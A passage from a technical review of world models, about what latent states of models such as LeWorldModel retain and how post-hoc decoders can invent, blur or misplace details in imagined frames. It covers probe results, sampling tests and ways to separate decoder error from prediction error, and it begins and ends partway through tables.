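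| Untrained network with random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The caption of the paper's opening figure says LeWorldModel keeps the bats, which is inconsistent with these numbers. An untrained network preserved the ball far better than the trained one, so training had removed it. LeWorldModel's loss rewards features that are easy to predict and that keep the latent states spread out. A slowly changing scoreboard meets both criteria, while a fast ball makes prediction harder. MotionJEPA uses the same encoder but adds a loss for predicting a summary of the difference between consecutive frames, which was enough to keep the ball. Karmann and colleagues also reduced LeWorldModel's error on the ball to 0.163 by tuning its settings for Pong.

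SLIM, a pushing task designed by Strohm, Wagner and colleagues in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), gives similar evidence with larger frames. It has several small objects in frames of 224 by 224 pixels. LeWorldModel succeeded in 98% of the paper's Push-T tests but in only 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM. A probe for the pusher's position was off by 163 pixels in a simulator frame 512 pixels wide, close to the error of about 165 pixels from always guessing the average position.

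Strohm and colleagues tested whether the objects' size caused the failure. Doubling the objects' radius quadrupled their area, but the model still failed in all 400 trials. The objects still rarely moved, so only about 0.36% of the frame changed per prediction step, as before. The researchers then made the objects lighter and the pusher larger and faster. When 1.65% of the frame changed per step, success rose to 53%. They conclude that the encoder drops objects when too little of the frame changes in response to the actions, because leaving them out then adds little to the prediction loss. The 1.65% figure is not a threshold for other tasks, since the model works well in Push-T, where only about 0.6% of the frame changes.

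Their repair doesn't change the size of the frame or the latent state. During training, an extra network predicts the action from two consecutive latent states, which forces the encoder to keep whatever the action changed. The probe's error for the pusher fell to 8.5 pixels, and success on SLIM rose from 0.3% to 35%. Shuffling the actions left the extra network nothing to learn, and the model failed as before. The repair may not suit every scene. In Karmann and colleagues' Pong, a model that relied only on this kind of training loss kept the bats, which the agent controls, but not the ball or the score.

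Decoded images of more realistic scenes show similar losses, though the cause is harder to establish. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) compares reconstructions on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. LeWorldModel's reconstructions kept the general layout but blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects. Doubling the decoder from 12 layers to 24 did not remove the errors, so a weak decoder is a less likely cause. The paper's own model kept the gripper, mug and plate more clearly. On a task called Cube, the model in *LeWAM* produces clearer images of the gripper than LeWorldModel and succeeds more often (86% against 64%), but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the higher success rate to the clearer images.

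In *IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of intuitive physics, NVIDIA's video model Cosmos failed to reconstruct a small ball that was still visible in the original video. The paper suggests that the part of Cosmos that compresses the video lost the ball because it was small, but calls this speculative.

A world model can also capture large irrelevant objects at the expense of small relevant ones. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) added two wobbling grey boxes, larger than the task objects, to a robot lifting task. Linear probes on a Dreamer model explained 81% of the variance in the boxes' state but only 46% of the variance in the state of the robot and its object. A loss that counts pixels would favour the larger boxes in this way. But on a can-moving task with the same kind of boxes, the figures were 1% for the boxes and 79% for the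 robot and its object, so the area an object covers is not the only influence on how well the model captures it.

### What LeWorldModel's images leave out

The missing-ball calculation also applies to a post-hoc decoder. If the latent state records the ball's position exactly, the best possible decoder would draw the ball, but doing so reduces the training loss so little that a real decoder may not have learned to by the end of training. A probe trained only to predict the ball's position can find information that the decoded image does not show, because its entire loss depends on that position.

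Maes and colleagues gave LeWorldModel three real frames and the recorded actions, then decoded the states it predicted into images. On Push-T, the imagined pusher and block follow the real ones closely. On Cube, in which a simulated robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down elsewhere, the images keep the layout of the scene and the movement of the cube but lose the angle of the gripper, especially in long rollouts.

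Two kinds of probe were trained to measure what the latent states contain. Linear probes compute a weighted sum of the 192 numbers in a state, and nonlinear probes are small neural networks. A correlation of 1 between a probe's output and the true value is perfect, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Environment | Quantity | LeWorldModel, linear | LeWorldModel, nonlinear | DINO-WM, nonlinear |
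|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Pusher position | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | Block position | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Push-T | Block angle | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Cube | Gripper position | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Cube | Gripper angle (yaw) | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.917 |
| Cube | Cube position | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

On Push-T, the latent state contains the block's angle, although a linear probe predicts it less accurately than a nonlinear one. In TwoRooms, a linear probe for the agent's position reached 0.996.

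In Cube, both the decoded images and the probes indicate that the latent state contains little about the gripper's angle. Even the nonlinear probe reached a correlation of only 0.213, which corresponds to less than 5% of the variance. The Push-T probes do read an angle well, but it is the angle of the T-shaped block, so their success does not show that the Cube images hide an angle that the model represents. The number of pixels is not the reason, because DINO-WM's encoder captures the gripper's angle, which must therefore be visible in the frames. DINO-WM has both a much larger latent state and a pretrained encoder, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of training.

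Hegde and colleagues come closer to showing that a decoded image can contain less information than the latent state. Their model, which has the same name as the one in *LeWAM*, produces decoded Push-T frames in which the block's rotation is blurry. Linear probes on its latent states predict the task state with an average correlation of 0.92, but that average covers positions as well as rotation, so it does not show how well the probes predict the angle.

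Maes and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel without decoding anything. They measured surprise, the gap between the model's prediction and what happened next, in TwoRooms, Push-T and Cube. In each environment, they compared an ordinary sequence with one where an object suddenly changed colour and another where objects jumped to random positions. In TwoRooms the object was the agent, and in Push-T both the pusher and the block jumped. The jumps raised surprise significantly in all three environments. The colour changes had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

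The jump result supports the probes' finding that the latent states contain positions. It doesn't show whether they contain finer details, such as the gripper's angle, because a jump to a random place is a large change. Maes and colleagues interpret the colour result as greater sensitivity to physical changes than to visual ones, but the latent states may instead contain little information about colour. The surprise test can also miss information that is present. DINO-WM showed no significant surprise when the cube jumped, although probes read the cube's position from the model's states almost perfectly.

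Predicted states can contain faint traces of an object too. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2, the video model behind V-JEPA 2-AC, and compared its prediction for the hidden region with the encodings of two videos, one with the ball and one without. About a quarter of a second after the ball disappeared, the predictions of one version of the model were closer to the video without the ball in all 60 scenes, which alone would suggest that no trace of the ball remained. Yet throughout the 3.5-second test, the predictions were measurably closer to the video with the ball than they were in control scenes where no ball appeared.

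## Detail supplied by the decoder

A decoder has to give every pixel a colour, even where the latent state has no information about what to show. If LeWorldModel's latent state omits the gripper's angle, the decoder still has to draw the gripper at some angle or blur it. It fills in the missing detail from patterns learned from its training images and, if it is a generative decoder, partly from random numbers.

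### What counts as invented detail

Invented detail is anything visible in a decoded image that comes from the decoder and not from the latent state. To make this exact, take two scenes o and o′ that differ in one respect only, such as the colour of a block, and suppose that the encoder gives both the same latent state:

enc(o) = enc(o′) = z

The decoder receives only z, so it cannot treat the two scenes differently. A deterministic decoder outputs the same image for both, and a generative decoder samples from the same distribution of images for both. The decoder therefore invents the block's colour, even if the colour happens to be right. The fixed green T in Push-T may be a detail that the decoder invents and always gets right, as long as nobody moves the T.

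The same definition applies to a predicted state, although there is no real image to start from. A detail is invented if scenes that differ in that detail would share the predicted state. In practice, two such scenes may have slightly different states. If the difference is too small to affect the decoder's output, the decoder still supplies the detail, although a probe might recover the true value from the state.

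Invented detail is easy to confuse with two other problems:

| Problem | What the latent state contains | What the decoded image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Only the block's rough position | A smear across the possible positions |
| Invented detail | Nothing about the block's colour | A block of some particular colour |
| False prediction | A definite position, but the real block ends up elsewhere | A block in the wrong place |

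A viewer can tell from blur that something is missing, but invented details and false predictions both look like ordinary parts of the picture. One frame can easily contain both, for example a block in the wrong place and in an invented colour. The two errors need different repairs. A better decoder would only draw the block more clearly in the wrong place, and a better predictor could not supply the right colour, because the encoder never stored it.

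Many papers use "hallucination" for either false predictions or errors present before any prediction, so the literature does not separate the two consistently. *MEND* (2026) defines "latent hallucination" as a false prediction, in which the predicted state is plausible as a vector but decodes to a scene that never happens. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) uses "perceptual hallucination" for errors present before any prediction, such as a reconstruction of an unfamiliar maze that shows the walls of a maze from the training data.

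### A block with no stored colour

Suppose a latent state contains a block's exact position but nothing about its colour. In the training images, 80% of the blocks were red and 20% blue, regardless of position. Each colour is represented by three values for red, green and blue, so a red block is (1, 0, 0) and a blue one is (0, 0, 1).

A deterministic decoder trained on squared error outputs the average of the compatible images, so it paints the block

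0.8 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 0, 1) = (0.8, 0, 0.2)

A decoder that averages the compatible images shows the block in a purplish red that appeared in no training image. The block's edges are perfectly sharp because its position is the same in all the compatible images. A generative decoder instead samples one of these images at random, so the block is pure red in 80% of samples and pure blue in 20%.

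The table gives the squared error for one pixel of the block, summed over the three colour values. The bottom row is for a decoder that always paints the more common colour.

| Decoder's output | Error if the block is red | Error if the block is blue | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed colour | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| Random draw | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Always red | 0 | 2 | 0.40 |

The random draw has twice the average error of the mixed colour. In general, wherever the latent state leaves something open, an image drawn at random from the compatible ones has exactly twice the expected squared error of their average. The random draw still looks better because it could pass for a real frame.

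A pure blue block is also more misleading than a purplish one. Someone who knows that blocks are either red or blue can tell from the purplish block that the colour is unsettled, but will naturally take a pure blue block to mean that the model expects blue. The decoder drew that blue without any information about the real block, which is still red in 80% of cases, so in this example each picture of a blue block is probably wrong.

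Deterministic decoders are not always safer. One trained on absolute error outputs the median, so it paints every block pure red if most training blocks were red. One trained on squared error outputs the average, which also gives no visible warning if the training data are lopsided enough. With 99% red blocks, the average is (0.99, 0, 0.01), which differs from pure red by about 2.5 of 256 brightness levels.

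### Missing and misplaced distractors in LeWAM

Hegde and colleagues report what may be a real case of invented position. They trained their model, LeWAM, on scenes with added distractors, objects that move but have no effect on the task. In Push-T, the distractors were a dot moving along a looping curve and a bar sliding along the top edge. In Lift, the robot lifting task, they were the two wobbling grey boxes described earlier.

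Hegde and colleagues gave LeWAM three real frames and the recorded actions, then used a plain feed-forward post-hoc decoder to show the five states it predicted next. The distractors are almost completely missing from the decoded Push-T frames, and the boxes in the decoded Lift frames are either missing or in the wrong place. The researchers believe the misplaced boxes result from "the decoder hallucinating".

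On both Push-T and Lift, linear probes applied to LeWAM's latent states explained none of the variance in the positions of the distractor boxes. The same kind of probe, applied to a comparison model that learns from reconstruction, explained 79% of the variance on Push-T and 86% on Lift. If LeWAM's states do not contain the boxes' positions, the positions in the images must come from the decoder.

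The evidence is good but not conclusive. Linear probes can miss information that a small neural network would find, as they partly did with the block's angle in LeWorldModel. On Lift, the probe's output also correlated weakly (0.16) with the boxes' true positions. If the states contain a little information about the boxes, the predictor could have misplaced them too.

If the decoder minimised squared error, the averaging result may explain why the two tasks look different. The dot in Push-T travels widely, so it covers any given spot in only a few training images and almost vanishes from their average. The boxes in Lift move only slightly, so the average would show each box near the middle of its range, a plausible position but usually a slightly wrong one.

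The missing dot is also a kind of invented detail, because the decoder has filled its place with plain background. LeWAM's states probably contain no prediction about the dot, but a viewer might conclude that LeWAM predicts it will disappear. The omission is harmless here, and even intended, because the dot is irrelevant to the task. It would be serious if the missing object were a person walking towards the robot.

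### A robot simulator with a generative decoder

Generative decoders are now part of working robot simulators. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, present a world model that a person can steer in real time, at 15 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card. It stays stable for more than ten minutes. Its decoder is a consistency model, a relative of the diffusion model that needs only a few steps to turn noise into an image. Training works as follows:

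1. The encoder compresses a frame o, usually 128 by 128 pixels, into a small grid of numbers z.
2. The same random noise, added to o at two different strengths, gives a noisier image x_t and a cleaner image x_s.
3. The decoder D receives x_t and z and learns to output x_s, by minimising w · ‖D(x_t, z) − x_s‖², where w is a weight that depends on the noise level.
4. The developers freeze the encoder and decoder, then train another consistency model to predict the next z from earlier ones and the robot's actions.

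When the simulator runs, the decoder starts from noise and a predicted z. The noise contains no information about the scene, so everything specific to this moment has to come from z. Where z doesn't specify a detail, the decoder's learned tendencies and the noise determine what appears.

The developers compared the simulator's output with recordings of six real robot tasks and one simulated task, over 192 steps, or about 19 seconds. The simulator's average PSNR was 25.8 decibels, compared with 20.8 for the best of four competitors, a community version of Dreamer 4. This is fair evidence that the large features of the frames are right, because random draws double the squared error, so a decoder that invented large parts of the scene would have scored badly.

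The score is a much weaker measure of whether small features are correct. The simulator's mean squared error was 0.005, the same as for a frame that is perfect except for a completely wrong patch of 9 by 9 pixels. A patch that size could contain the end of a rope or one piece of a pile that the robot is sweeping.

The developers also ran robot policies on four tasks, both in the simulator and on a real robot, from 20 starting arrangements per task. Simulated and real scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.99, although on three of the tasks the policies tended to do slightly better in the simulator. The simulator also produced useful training data. Diffusion Policy, a standard method for learning from demonstrations, averaged 87.9% after training on 100 simulated episodes per task and 90.3% after 100 real ones.

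The policies see only decoded frames, so these results depend on the predictor and the decoder together. They show that the frames are accurate enough to rank policies and to train them. They do not show that any particular frame is correct, because each point in the correlation is an average over 20 runs. They also do not show which details come from z, and the paper reports no test of the latent states themselves, such as training probes or decoding one state several times. If a frame shows a mug with its handle pointing left, the angle may have been in z or the decoder may have supplied it. The difference may hardly matter for training a policy, where a variety of plausible mugs could even be useful, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model predicts about this mug.

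### Drawing many images from one latent state

The randomness of a generative decoder can also help show which details it supplied. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) built a diffusion model called RCDM that generates images from the vectors that image-recognition networks compute. They generated several images from the same vector, each from different starting noise. They took whatever stayed the same across the images to be represented in the vector, and whatever varied to be filled in by the decoder. In the example above, the block would stay in one place while its colour changed from image to image.

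They used the test on networks that learn from images without labels. Such a network is usually trained with a small extra network on top, called the projector, which people discard afterwards. The images RCDM drew from the vectors of 2,048 numbers below the projector closely resembled one another and preserved even the pose and size of an animal. The images it drew from the projector's output varied much more. Simple classifiers were also about 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the projector's output than on the vectors below it. This agreement is encouraging because the classifiers don't use a decoder.

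*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applied the test to predictions, which brings it closer to world models. The paper introduced I-JEPA, a model that sees part of a still image and predicts the latent vectors of a hidden region. The researchers froze the model, trained a decoder with the RCDM method, and used it to generate several images for each prediction. The images consistently showed the right part of an object in the right pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car. Fine detail and background varied between images, and the paper concludes that the predictor discards them.

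This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the decoder received only the average of the predictor's output vectors, and averaging may have removed some of the detail. The test shows what the decoder's input contains, which may be less than what the model represents.

If a world model's predictor also samples, as in the robot simulator above, the test requires decoding one predicted state repeatedly, because rerunning the whole rollout would mix in variation from the predictor.

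### When a constant detail is only a habit

The test cannot distinguish a detail that stays constant across draws because the latent state contains it from one that stays constant because the decoder always produces it. If every block in the training images was red, every draw will show a red block, whatever the state contains.

A weaker bias can have the same effect if the decoder draws only a few images. Bordes and colleagues show seven images per vector in one comparison and three in another. The table gives the chance that every draw comes out red when the latent state contains no information about colour.

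| Share of red blocks in training | 3 draws | 7 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 21% | 1% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the decoder fills in an undetermined detail the same way 80% of the time, twenty draws are usually enough to reveal the alternative, but they aren't if it does so 99% of the time. This matters most for rare events, which are often what people most want to see in an imagined future. If 99% of the grasps in a robot's training recordings succeed, and the latent state doesn't determine whether the gripper holds the cup, nearly every draw will show the cup held firmly.

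Changing the scene is a better way to detect detail that the decoder supplies by default. Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph, encoded the altered version and checked whether the decoded images changed accordingly. The images changed when the researchers resized the object or removed the colour, but not when they shifted the photograph vertically. To test the block's colour, one could paint it blue and encode the new image. If the decoded images show a blue block, the latent state contains the colour. If the block stays red, the encoder may have dropped the colour, or the decoder may never have learned to draw a blue block.

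Bordes and colleagues found a decoder that could not draw what the vector contained. They encoded segmentation masks of street scenes from the Cityscapes collection. These masks show each type of object, such as road or car, in a single flat colour. An RCDM trained on photographs from the ImageNet collection could not reproduce the masks. Another, trained on masks, reproduced them almost exactly from the same encoder's vectors, so the vectors did contain the information. Variation in a detail between draws therefore does not establish whether the vector contains it, and neither does constancy.

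Some researchers advise training the decoder on the type of image under study. This is only partly possible for a world model, because a post-hoc decoder is trained on the states of real images, not on predicted states.

In another check, they fed RCDM's images back into the encoder and searched among 50,000 images for the one with the most similar vector. The original image was almost always the closest match with DINO, a network trained without labels, and had an average rank of 5.65 with a network trained on labels. This shows that RCDM's images agree with the vectors they came from, but the check cannot detect invented detail. For example, an encoder that ignores colour gives a red block and a blue block the same vector, so both images pass.

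### Brain scans and medical images

Researchers who reconstruct pictures from brain activity face the same problem, with a brain scan in place of the latent state. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examines two methods that translate scans into image and text features, from which a diffusion model draws the picture. Both had produced impressive results on a popular dataset whose images fell into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes and giraffes, which the training and test sets shared. On a dataset designed to avoid such overlap, the methods drew realistic scenes even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape. For one method, the researchers also shuffled the scan data, which destroyed all information about the picture. They still got convincing results by generating five images and keeping the one most similar to the original,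 as the method's developers had done. In a separate test, features predicted from the scans almost never identified the right image among 8,860 candidates. Even when given the true features of a picture, the diffusion models drew something with a similar meaning but a different appearance. The paper concludes that the methods mostly combine "classification" and "hallucination". *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025) continues the dispute by reanalysing a 2024 study on reconstructing mental images. The shuffling control would be just as useful for world models, since a decoder that draws convincing futures from shuffled latent states is supplying them itself.

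In medical imaging, the separation can be exact. An MRI scanner that takes fewer measurements than usual records g = Hθ + n, where θ is the true image, H describes the scanner and n is noise. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) splits the image into θ_meas, which the measurements determine, and θ_null, which the scanner cannot detect because Hθ_null = 0. Any content in the null part of a reconstruction must come from prior assumptions, such as what a neural network has learned about typical brains. Subtracting the true null part from the reconstructed one gives a map of the hallucinations. False structures that noise causes in the measured part do not count as hallucinations, much as a false prediction does not count as invented detail. In simulations with a third of the usual measurements, a network trained on 2,500 scans of adult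 brains was scored on the regions where the maps showed the most concentrated errors. Its median similarity to the true image (where 1 means identical) was 0.84 for new adult scans but 0.75 for scans of children from another dataset. Two methods that used no training images scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on both groups, so the network's learned assumptions helped only with brains like those it had trained on. World models cannot be split this cleanly, because their encoders are not linear. The map of the null part also requires the true image, which exists for a simulation or a recording but not for a future that hasn't happened yet.

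## Separating decoder error from prediction error

When a recording shows what really happened, researchers can compare an imagined frame with the real one. They cannot tell from a difference between the two which network caused it, but also comparing the reconstruction of the real frame helps to narrow down the cause.

### The three-row comparison

Researchers usually arrange the images in three rows, as in the V-JEPA 2-AC example: real frames oₜ from a recording, their reconstructions D(zₜ), and frames D(ẑₜ) imagined using the recorded actions.

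The predictor plays no part in the reconstruction, so a difference between the real frame and the reconstruction must come from the encoder or the decoder. The reconstruction and the imagined frame come from the same decoder and differ only in the state it receives. People therefore usually read a difference between these two as prediction error. For each pixel,

D(ẑₜ) − oₜ = [D(zₜ) − oₜ] + [D(ẑₜ) − D(zₜ)]

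Decoder error and prediction error can cancel. If a pixel has brightness 0.5 in the real frame, 0.6 in the reconstruction and 0.5 in the imagined frame, the imagined pixel matches the real one even though each error is 0.1 in size. For the same reason, subtracting the reconstruction's mean squared error from the imagined frame's does not give the prediction error. The imagined frame has to be compared directly with the reconstruction.

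In Hegde and colleagues' Push-T images, for example, the block's rotation is blurry in the imagined frames, but it is just as blurry in the images decoded from the real frames at the start. The blur was there before the model predicted anything, so it is not evidence of a bad prediction.

Even when a recording exists, the comparison does not separate information lost by the encoder from information lost by the decoder. Separating them requires a probe or a better decoder. Agreement across all three rows also does not prove that the latent state contains a detail, because an invented detail can happen to be right. Most plans a planner evaluates are never carried out, so there are no real frames to compare them with.

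*LeWAM* kept the displayed episodes out of the decoder's training data and always showed the lowest-numbered of three recorded episodes, which left little room to pick flattering examples.

Comparing two world models is harder, because each needs its own decoder. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) shows decoded rollouts from a model trained on reconstruction and from a JEPA model. The reconstruction model kept far more visual information, while the JEPA model was more accurate in some of the four randomly chosen rollouts. The paper warns that the decoders may account for part of the difference, since one was trained with its encoder and the other was added afterwards. Reconstructions from both models would help, because if a detail is missing from a model's reconstructions, its absence from the rollouts is not evidence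 of a prediction error.

### LePlanner's two decoders

Bansal and colleagues trained one decoder for TwoRooms and another for Push-T. Both take the 192 numbers that LeWorldModel's predictor works with. Before interpreting any imagined frames, the researchers measured how well each decoder reconstructs real ones:

| Decoder and test frames | Decoder's MSE | MSE of the average image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
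| TwoRooms, episodes not used in training | 0.000006 | 0.00193 | 324 |
| Push-T, frames held out from the training data | 0.00068 | 0.00482 | 7.1 |
| Push-T, fresh frames | 0.00128 | 0.00473 | 3.7 |

The Push-T decoder's advantage over the average image is half as large on fresh frames as in an easier test that held out single frames instead of whole episodes. Many frames in the easier test were probably near-copies of training frames. The researchers consider the Push-T decoder good enough to locate the block and the pusher, but warn against treating its blur as evidence about the world model. The TwoRooms decoder is accurate enough that they read its images as the world model's behaviour.

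They then show one rollout for each environment. They chose the trials before looking at any images, so that appearance would not influence the choice. Each column covers one block of the plan, normally five actions, and gives the drift, the mean squared error between the predicted state and the encoding of the real frame.

In TwoRooms, the drift is 0.101 in the first block and about 1.85 in the second. During LeWorldModel's training, SIGReg pushes each latent number towards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If it succeeded perfectly, the states of two unrelated scenes would differ by 1 + 1 = 2 on this scale. By this rough comparison, a drift of 1.85 suggests that the predicted state has little in common with the true one.

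According to the figure's caption, the agent in the imagined frames gets stuck at the wall between the rooms, whereas the real one goes through the door. The reconstructions match the real frames throughout, so an inaccurate decoder is an unlikely explanation. But the text of the paper describes the opposite failure, in which the predictor crosses a wall "when it should not". The two descriptions cannot both fit this rollout, and the caption is probably the better guide because it describes these particular images.

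Only the first block is complete. The other four are partial and padded, and according to the caption, their drift is not directly comparable with the first block's. The padding might explain the stall, because a predictor given no movement commands should leave the agent where it is. The figure is therefore good evidence that the model predicted the first block well, but much weaker evidence about how it handles walls. The episode still succeeded, with the agent 15.5 pixels from its target, within the tolerance of 16. Bansal and colleagues take this as an argument for replanning, since a controller that replans after every block relies mainly on the accurate part of the rollout.

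On Push-T, the drift grows gradually over the five blocks (0.009, 0.029, 0.040, 0.063 and 0.074), and the imagined T-shaped object stays close to the real one. The reconstructions are visibly blurrier than the real frames, so most of the blur in the imagined frames comes from the decoder.

The decoders also show how LePlanner improves a plan over three revisions. The researchers decoded the plan's predicted end before and after each revision. In TwoRooms, the predicted distance to the goal fell from 1.30 to 1.19, then 0.34, then 0.19, and the decoded agent moved towards the goal. On Push-T, the first revision brought nearly all the improvement, from 0.12 to 0.03. These images have no real frames beside them, so they show only where the model predicts each plan will end, and that prediction could be wrong in the same way as the TwoRooms rollout.

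### Decoded subgoals in *Mind the Gap*

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used a similar comparison to find out why a planner failed. They added a long-range planner to a frozen LeWorldModel to help it reach distant goals. The long-range planner searches over macro-actions, which are compressed summaries of several actions, and predicts a latent state for the original planner to aim at. But on Push-T goals 50 steps away, the success rate fell from 52.7% to 38.7%.

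The researchers first checked whether the long-range predictions still contained a usable picture of the scene. They decoded the encodings of real future frames and the model's predictions of those encodings, then compared both sets of decoded images with the real frames. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Decoded from | PSNR | SSIM |
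|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the real future frame | 36.9 dB | 0.991 |
| Predicted state | 33.1 dB | 0.983 |

The paper reports a mean squared error of 0.0097 for the imagined frames, about 2.4 times the 0.0040 for the reconstructions, but both rows keep the main shapes and the agent's position. These errors fit the PSNR values only if pixel values span about 4.4 units instead of 1, so they are not comparable with Bansal and colleagues' errors. Caselli and colleagues conclude that the failures more likely come from planning than from a complete loss of visual information.

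They then decoded the subgoals that the planner had chosen. These images were diffuse, and the block's position was unclear. Two tests that do not involve a decoder also point to the subgoals. When the researchers replaced them with encodings of real future frames, success rose to 73.3%. They also measured the latent error of the first and second predicted subgoals:

| Source of the macro-actions | Error at the first subgoal | Error at the second subgoal |
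|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| The planner's search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search had found macro-actions that appeared to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a poor intermediate state. When the researchers restricted the search to macro-actions close to those in the training data, the decoded subgoals became sharper, and success rose from 38.7% to 48.7% for goals 50 steps away and from 15.3% to 32.7% for goals 75 steps away.

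In this case, the blurry images coincided with a fault in the planner. The images alone were not enough to establish that fault, because the search had produced states unlike those used to train the decoder.

### When predicted states are unlike encoded ones

The main objection to the three-row comparison is that a post-hoc decoder usually learns only from encoder states. Its training doesn't determine what it should draw for a predicted state far from all of these. It could draw a malformed object or a realistic scene that has little to do with the prediction.

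Suppose that the predicted state ẑ stands for some scene, and let z* be the state that the encoder would give that scene. Then

D(ẑ) − D(z) = [D(z*) − D(z)] + [D(ẑ) − D(z*)]

The bracket with z* and z is the prediction error. The bracket with ẑ and z* is the decoder's error in decoding an unfamiliar state. The images show only the sum of the two. There is also no simple way to compute z*, because a state far from every encoding may not represent any particular scene.

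*Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) probably contains an example. The researchers reduced DINO-WM's weights to four bits each, which saves memory but distorts the latent states, and used the original decoder to turn its predictions into images. The T-shaped block was misshapen one step into the rollout. By the fifth step its shape was more coherent, but its position and angle were still wrong.

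| Error | After 1 step | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Latent MSE, compared with the unreduced model's prediction | 1.449 | 0.473 |
| Image MSE, compared with the real frame | 0.00362 | 0.00600 |

The paper's explanation is that the predictor uses the three most recent states, which from the fourth step on are all its own predictions, so the distorted encoder states no longer enter directly. The misshapen T was therefore probably the decoder's response to distorted states, not a prediction that the block would bend. The more coherent image was also further from reality, so someone judging by the shape would have trusted the wrong frame. This is a single sequence, though, and reducing the weights may disturb the states more than an ordinary rollout does.

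Shah and Shrestha (2026) studied ordinary rollouts in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*. Their system is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, observed at 64 points instead of through a camera. They measured the distance between each predicted state and the encoding of the true state at that time, scaled so that 1 is the average distance between unrelated states. The distance reached 0.39 after 3.9 time units and eventually approached 1.

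They take this as evidence that rollouts leave the range of states the decoder was trained on, but the measurement does not quite show that. A predicted state can be far from the true one and still be exactly what the encoder would output for some other situation. In that case the decoder works normally and the error is in the prediction.

A comparison with a second model is more informative. Shah and Shrestha trained it to decode its own rollouts as well, with the error measured against the true future. The second model decoded more accurately even at equal distances from the true state:

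| Distance from the true state | Decoded error, standard training | Decoded error, with rollouts decoded in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

This suggests that some of the standard model's error came from its decoder. But the extra loss also changed the encoder and the predictor, and Shah and Shrestha do not claim to know how much each contributed. With the extra loss, forecasts stayed accurate enough for 6.97 time units, up from 3.87. The size of the effect may differ for images. PlaNet's developers had considered the same kind of training but judged that it would take too much computation for image models.

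### Training the decoder on different states

In *Valdi*, Lindenberg and Chitta (2026) offer one reply to the objection. Their world model controls a car in a simple racing game. For each trained model, they recorded the frames it encountered while driving and trained a separate decoder on the encodings of those frames. They say the decoded futures therefore reflect the model's predictions "rather than an out-of-distribution mapping".

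Recording each model's own driving reduces the risk that a decoder trained only on skilled driving will misdraw a car that has left the track. But the encoder still produces every training state from a real frame. The training data doesn't include the predicted states that the decoder later has to draw, so the objection still applies.

Other researchers train the decoder on predicted states. Caselli and colleagues first used encoder states alone, then minimised

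L = ‖D(z) − o‖² + 0.5 · ‖D(ẑ) − o‖²

where o is the real future frame in both terms. The decoder in *Qantara* (2026), which presents another JEPA model, learns from predicted states while the model itself is training. Its loss does not affect the encoder or the predictor.

This makes predicted states familiar to the decoder but creates a new difficulty, because the decoder learns to draw the real future whatever the predicted state says. By the averaging result, a decoder trained only on predicted states does best by outputting

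D(ẑ) = E[o | ẑ]

If the predictor always places a block five pixels too far to the left, the decoder can learn to draw it five pixels further to the right, so the error doesn't appear in the image. The error remains in the latent state, where it still affects a planner that compares ẑ with the encoding of a goal image. Caselli and colleagues' decoder has less freedom to make such corrections because it must also draw encoder states correctly.

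Errors that remain visible with this kind of decoder are therefore stronger evidence that the predictor is at fault. In *Qantara*'s decoded rollouts, the overall scene stays coherent, but the angle of the Push-T block, the angle of the gripper in Cube and the agent's position in TwoRooms drift after a few steps. This decoder had trained on predictions, so the drift is unlikely to come from decoding unfamiliar states.

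A decoder trained on encoder states may exaggerate prediction errors, while one trained on predicted states may hide them. Applying both to the same rollout would be a useful check, because a displacement that appears in both images probably comes from the prediction.

Even a decoder trained on predictions may not have been trained on the kind it is later used to decode. Caselli and colleagues trained their decoder on predictions based on recorded actions, not on the unusual states that the planner's search selected as subgoals. Their case against those subgoals is convincing mainly because of the success rates and latent errors, which do not depend on the decoder.

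### Failures by stage across 210 tasks

The examples so far come from a few environments and often from single rollouts. In June 2026, Hansen and Wang published a much larger study. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 episodes from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. It contains 427 hours of video at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 23 million frames, with the actions and rewards. The behaviour ranges from random actions to expert control and human play. Researchers can run every task live, so they can collect more data where a model fails.

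Hansen and Wang trained a world model of 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept 10 for testing. The model follows the design of Dreamer 4.

They distinguish three kinds of failure, which they call hallucinations:

| Kind | Where it arises | How they test for it | Example |
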